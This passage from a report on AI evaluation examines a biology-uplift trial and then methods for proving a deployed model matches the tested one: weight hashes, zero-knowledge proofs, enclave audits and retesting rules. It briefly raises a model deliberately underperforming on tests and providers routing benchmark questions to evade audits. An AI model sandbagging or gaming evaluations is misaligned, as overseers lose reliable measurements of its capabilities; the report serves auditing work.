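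There were some signs that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis combining the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison.

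A developer can't infer from a high virology score that its model would help a beginner make a virus, or cite this trial as proof that it wouldn't. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were beginners, so the trial doesn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. It also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

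A more decisive trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. If participants earned $20 an hour and attended as regularly as they did in this trial, their pay alone would come to about $1.9 million. For comparison, the government's agreement with the contractor Signature Science for testing the chemical and biological abilities of AI models has a ceiling of $3 million. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory work ended, and developers had released newer models by then.

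A smaller trial could focus on molecular cloning, the task in which the models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Researchers could give half of the participants a 2025 model and the other half a 2026 model. If the newer model gave better advice but didn't help more people finish the task, evaluators would know not to use the accuracy of a model's advice to measure how much it helps people.

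## Proving that the tested model is the deployed model

Even a well-designed test measures only one set of weights, in one harness, with one set of safeguards. A developer can change any of these before or after release and keep the same product name.

A model's evaluation results can depend heavily on its exact configuration. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On cyber tasks, Mythos 5 scores modestly above Mythos Preview and far above Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect cyber requests and Opus 4.8 answers them instead. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block these requests altogether, Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. Anthropic therefore used one set of capability results to support two release decisions, releasing Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted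 partners. It split its next model the same way in September, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The name "Fable 5" covers more than one system. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to Opus automatically, but outside developers who use its Messages API don't get this fallback by default. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed a safeguard against helping rival AI developers so that it sent flagged requests to an Opus model. Anyone who had tested that safeguard on launch day had results for a system that was no longer available.

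Companies that run models for customers may also switch them quietly to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can substitute a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its weights less precisely. A dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. Regulators can run into the same problem. In proceedings against xAI in late 2025, nobody could definitively distinguish the version of Grok that had produced harmful output from the one xAI deployed to fix it, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026).

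Outsiders can try to identify a model from its answers, but *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which such methods failed to detect quantised substitutes. Brundage and colleagues think the limits of these techniques need more rigorous study. Cryptography and secure hardware can provide stronger evidence.

### Fingerprints of weights and settings

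A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly build a different file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash before a test, anyone who later has access to the weights can check that they match the tested ones. The developer can also combine the weights with a random number before hashing them. The result, called a commitment, reveals nothing about the weights but still prevents the developer from later passing off different weights as the committed ones.

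The developer should commit to a model before seeing the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that sees the audit data before it commits, so it could build a model just to pass.

A hash of the weights alone would be identical for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes recording several hashes together:

(H(*θ*), H(*I*), H(*S*), H(*C*), *t*)

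Here *θ* is the weights, *I* the rules that steer or filter the output, *S* the settings for choosing each word, *C* the software that runs the model, and *t* the time. The developer would also sign every change to the rules and add it to a log that reveals tampering. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same H(*θ*) but a different H(*I*). Fable 5's record should also include its classifiers and Opus 4.8, which answers some of the requests sent to Fable 5. For an agent, the record should cover the tools and the rest of the harness.

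The main weakness of a published hash is that outsiders usually can't read the weights to check it. A developer could publish the hash of the tested model and run a different one, because an ordinary answer doesn't show which weights produced it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested having secure hardware calculate the hash during training, testing and deployment. It estimated that this was one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips are secure enough.

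### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, which for an AI model are the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. Their method has four steps:

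1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way.
3. For each answer, the developer proves that weights with a particular hash produced it from that question. It then publishes the proofs with the score.
4. After release, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it.

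The developer doesn't have to prove that every answer came from the tested model if users pick which answers to challenge at random. Suppose the developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of answers. With 30 random challenges, the chance of catching at least one substitution is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰).

Proofs take a lot of computation, though. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte proving key for a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and each token needs its own proof. A 1,000-token answer would take about 32 days on one machine, although many machines could share the work. They acknowledge that their system is too slow for frontier models.

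Later systems handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters.

| System | Parameters | Proving time | What the time covers |
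|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes | One token |
| Wang | 671 billion | 57 hours | One matrix multiplication |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | One run of the model |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds | The main operations for 512 tokens |

Wang's model is the closest to frontier size, but he used a single workstation and timed only some of the model's components, not a complete proof. He expects graphics processors to make the method several orders of magnitude faster.

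Liang and colleagues put the steps in the right order. The auditor chooses the measure and the acceptable range, then the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor picks the test texts last. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. But the researchers estimated the 131 seconds needed to produce it by adding up timings of separate operations on synthetic data, and didn't time a complete proof of a real model. The auditor must also know the model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret.

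The method proves the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a given text. This could work for questions with a fixed answer, but it doesn't show what an agent can do over thousands of steps. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. Even if an auditor could split an attempt of that length into 512-token pieces, proving them all at 131 seconds each would take almost 300 days. The proof would also have to cover how the simulated network responded.

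Faster methods involve compromises. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, which shortens the wait if many machines work in parallel, but the computation still has to be done. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* lets a user check a proof in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a developer with valuable weights might not want to answer many challenges.

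### Tests inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*, 2025) use both features to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test to the developer.

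The enclave starts from published software and produces an attestation. The developer and the auditor check it, then send in the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result and signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The record goes into a public log. After release, a second enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the log, and each answer comes with a signature that the user can check.

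Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on Llama-3.1-8B with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no graphics processor, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but its price table shows $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, which is 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of a CPU without an enclave, so the enclave only roughly doubled the cost.

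The researchers also had to quantise the model to make it fit. Their design lets an enclave do this and sign a record proving that the smaller version came from the original, but the record does not prove that the two perform equally well. The quantised model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, while the more precise one scored 58.9%. Part of that gap came from the models' different limits on text length.

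Newer graphics processors have removed most of the overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes chips that also encrypt the links between graphics processors, which matters because frontier models are too large for a single processor.

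In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported the first use of an enclave to test a company's secret model with another organisation's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, assessed the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

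This is a commercial model, but it fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers leave larger models, which need a whole cluster, to future work, so none of these methods has yet produced a verified test result for a frontier-scale model. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. If its secret keys leak, an attacker can forge attestations. A flaw in the software inside the enclave can also expose the model or the questions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which manufacturer's signature to trust, but then breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the model or the questions.

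AVERI had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires. In that design, each side can hide parts of its code, and software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Google couldn't remove all its proprietary functions in time, so some of its code escaped this check. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the attestation. AVERI knew that some of the code couldn't be inspected and accepted the arrangement. The pilot still protected the questions better than sending them to Google through its ordinary service, but it wouldn't fully reassure an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating.

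### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can be valid even if the score comes from a bad test. If the answer key is wrong, the proof confirms only that the model got that score with the wrong key. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

Weak elicitation can also go unnoticed. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two harness settings, and either score could have come with a valid proof for the same weights. A complete fingerprint would record the settings, so an expert could criticise them, but it wouldn't show whether better settings existed or whether the model had deliberately underperformed.

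A proof also can't show that the fingerprinted model is the only one in use. A developer could have a restricted model tested and use a stronger one internally. It could also test many versions and publish the proof only for the score that suited it. Attaching a signature to every answer sent to customers would expose a substitution in that product, but not a separate model on the company's own servers. Auditors would need the access that comes with the higher AI Assurance Levels to look for such a model.

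### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the conditions they depend on change. Hashes could reveal some of those changes immediately, but a single hash of the whole system would be impractical because it would change after every security patch. A regulator that demanded a full retest each time would soon have to grant exceptions. With separate hashes for different parts of the system, the rule can require only the tests relevant to what changed.

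| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New weights, including any further training | Capabilities and safeguards |
| Quantised weights | A random sample of both, compared with the original model's results |
| New tools, longer memory or a larger token budget | Capabilities with the new set-up, and safeguards against misuse of it |
| A new classifier, fallback model or group of users | Safeguards |
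| A new jailbreak | Safeguards, on any model where the method might work |
| A better elicitation method | Capabilities, starting with models that scored just below a danger threshold |

Anthropic's change to Fable 5 two days after launch would fall in the fourth row. It altered a safeguard but not the weights, so the existing results for Mythos 5's hacking ability still applied. New weights can matter a great deal even when the model's name stays the same, as AISI found with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

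A retesting rule should compare each update with the last fully tested version, not with the previous update. Otherwise a developer could make ten updates that each raise a model's success rate by 3 percentage points without triggering a retest, although the total increase would be 30 points. An outside evaluator should also help decide which changes are minor, because the developer saves time and money whenever it avoids a test.

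The last two events in the table don't change any hash. Fable 5 itself didn't change when Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to its suspension, so a monitor that checked only for new hashes would have raised no alarm. Developers and evaluators therefore need a way to report new jailbreaks and elicitation methods to whoever can order a retest.
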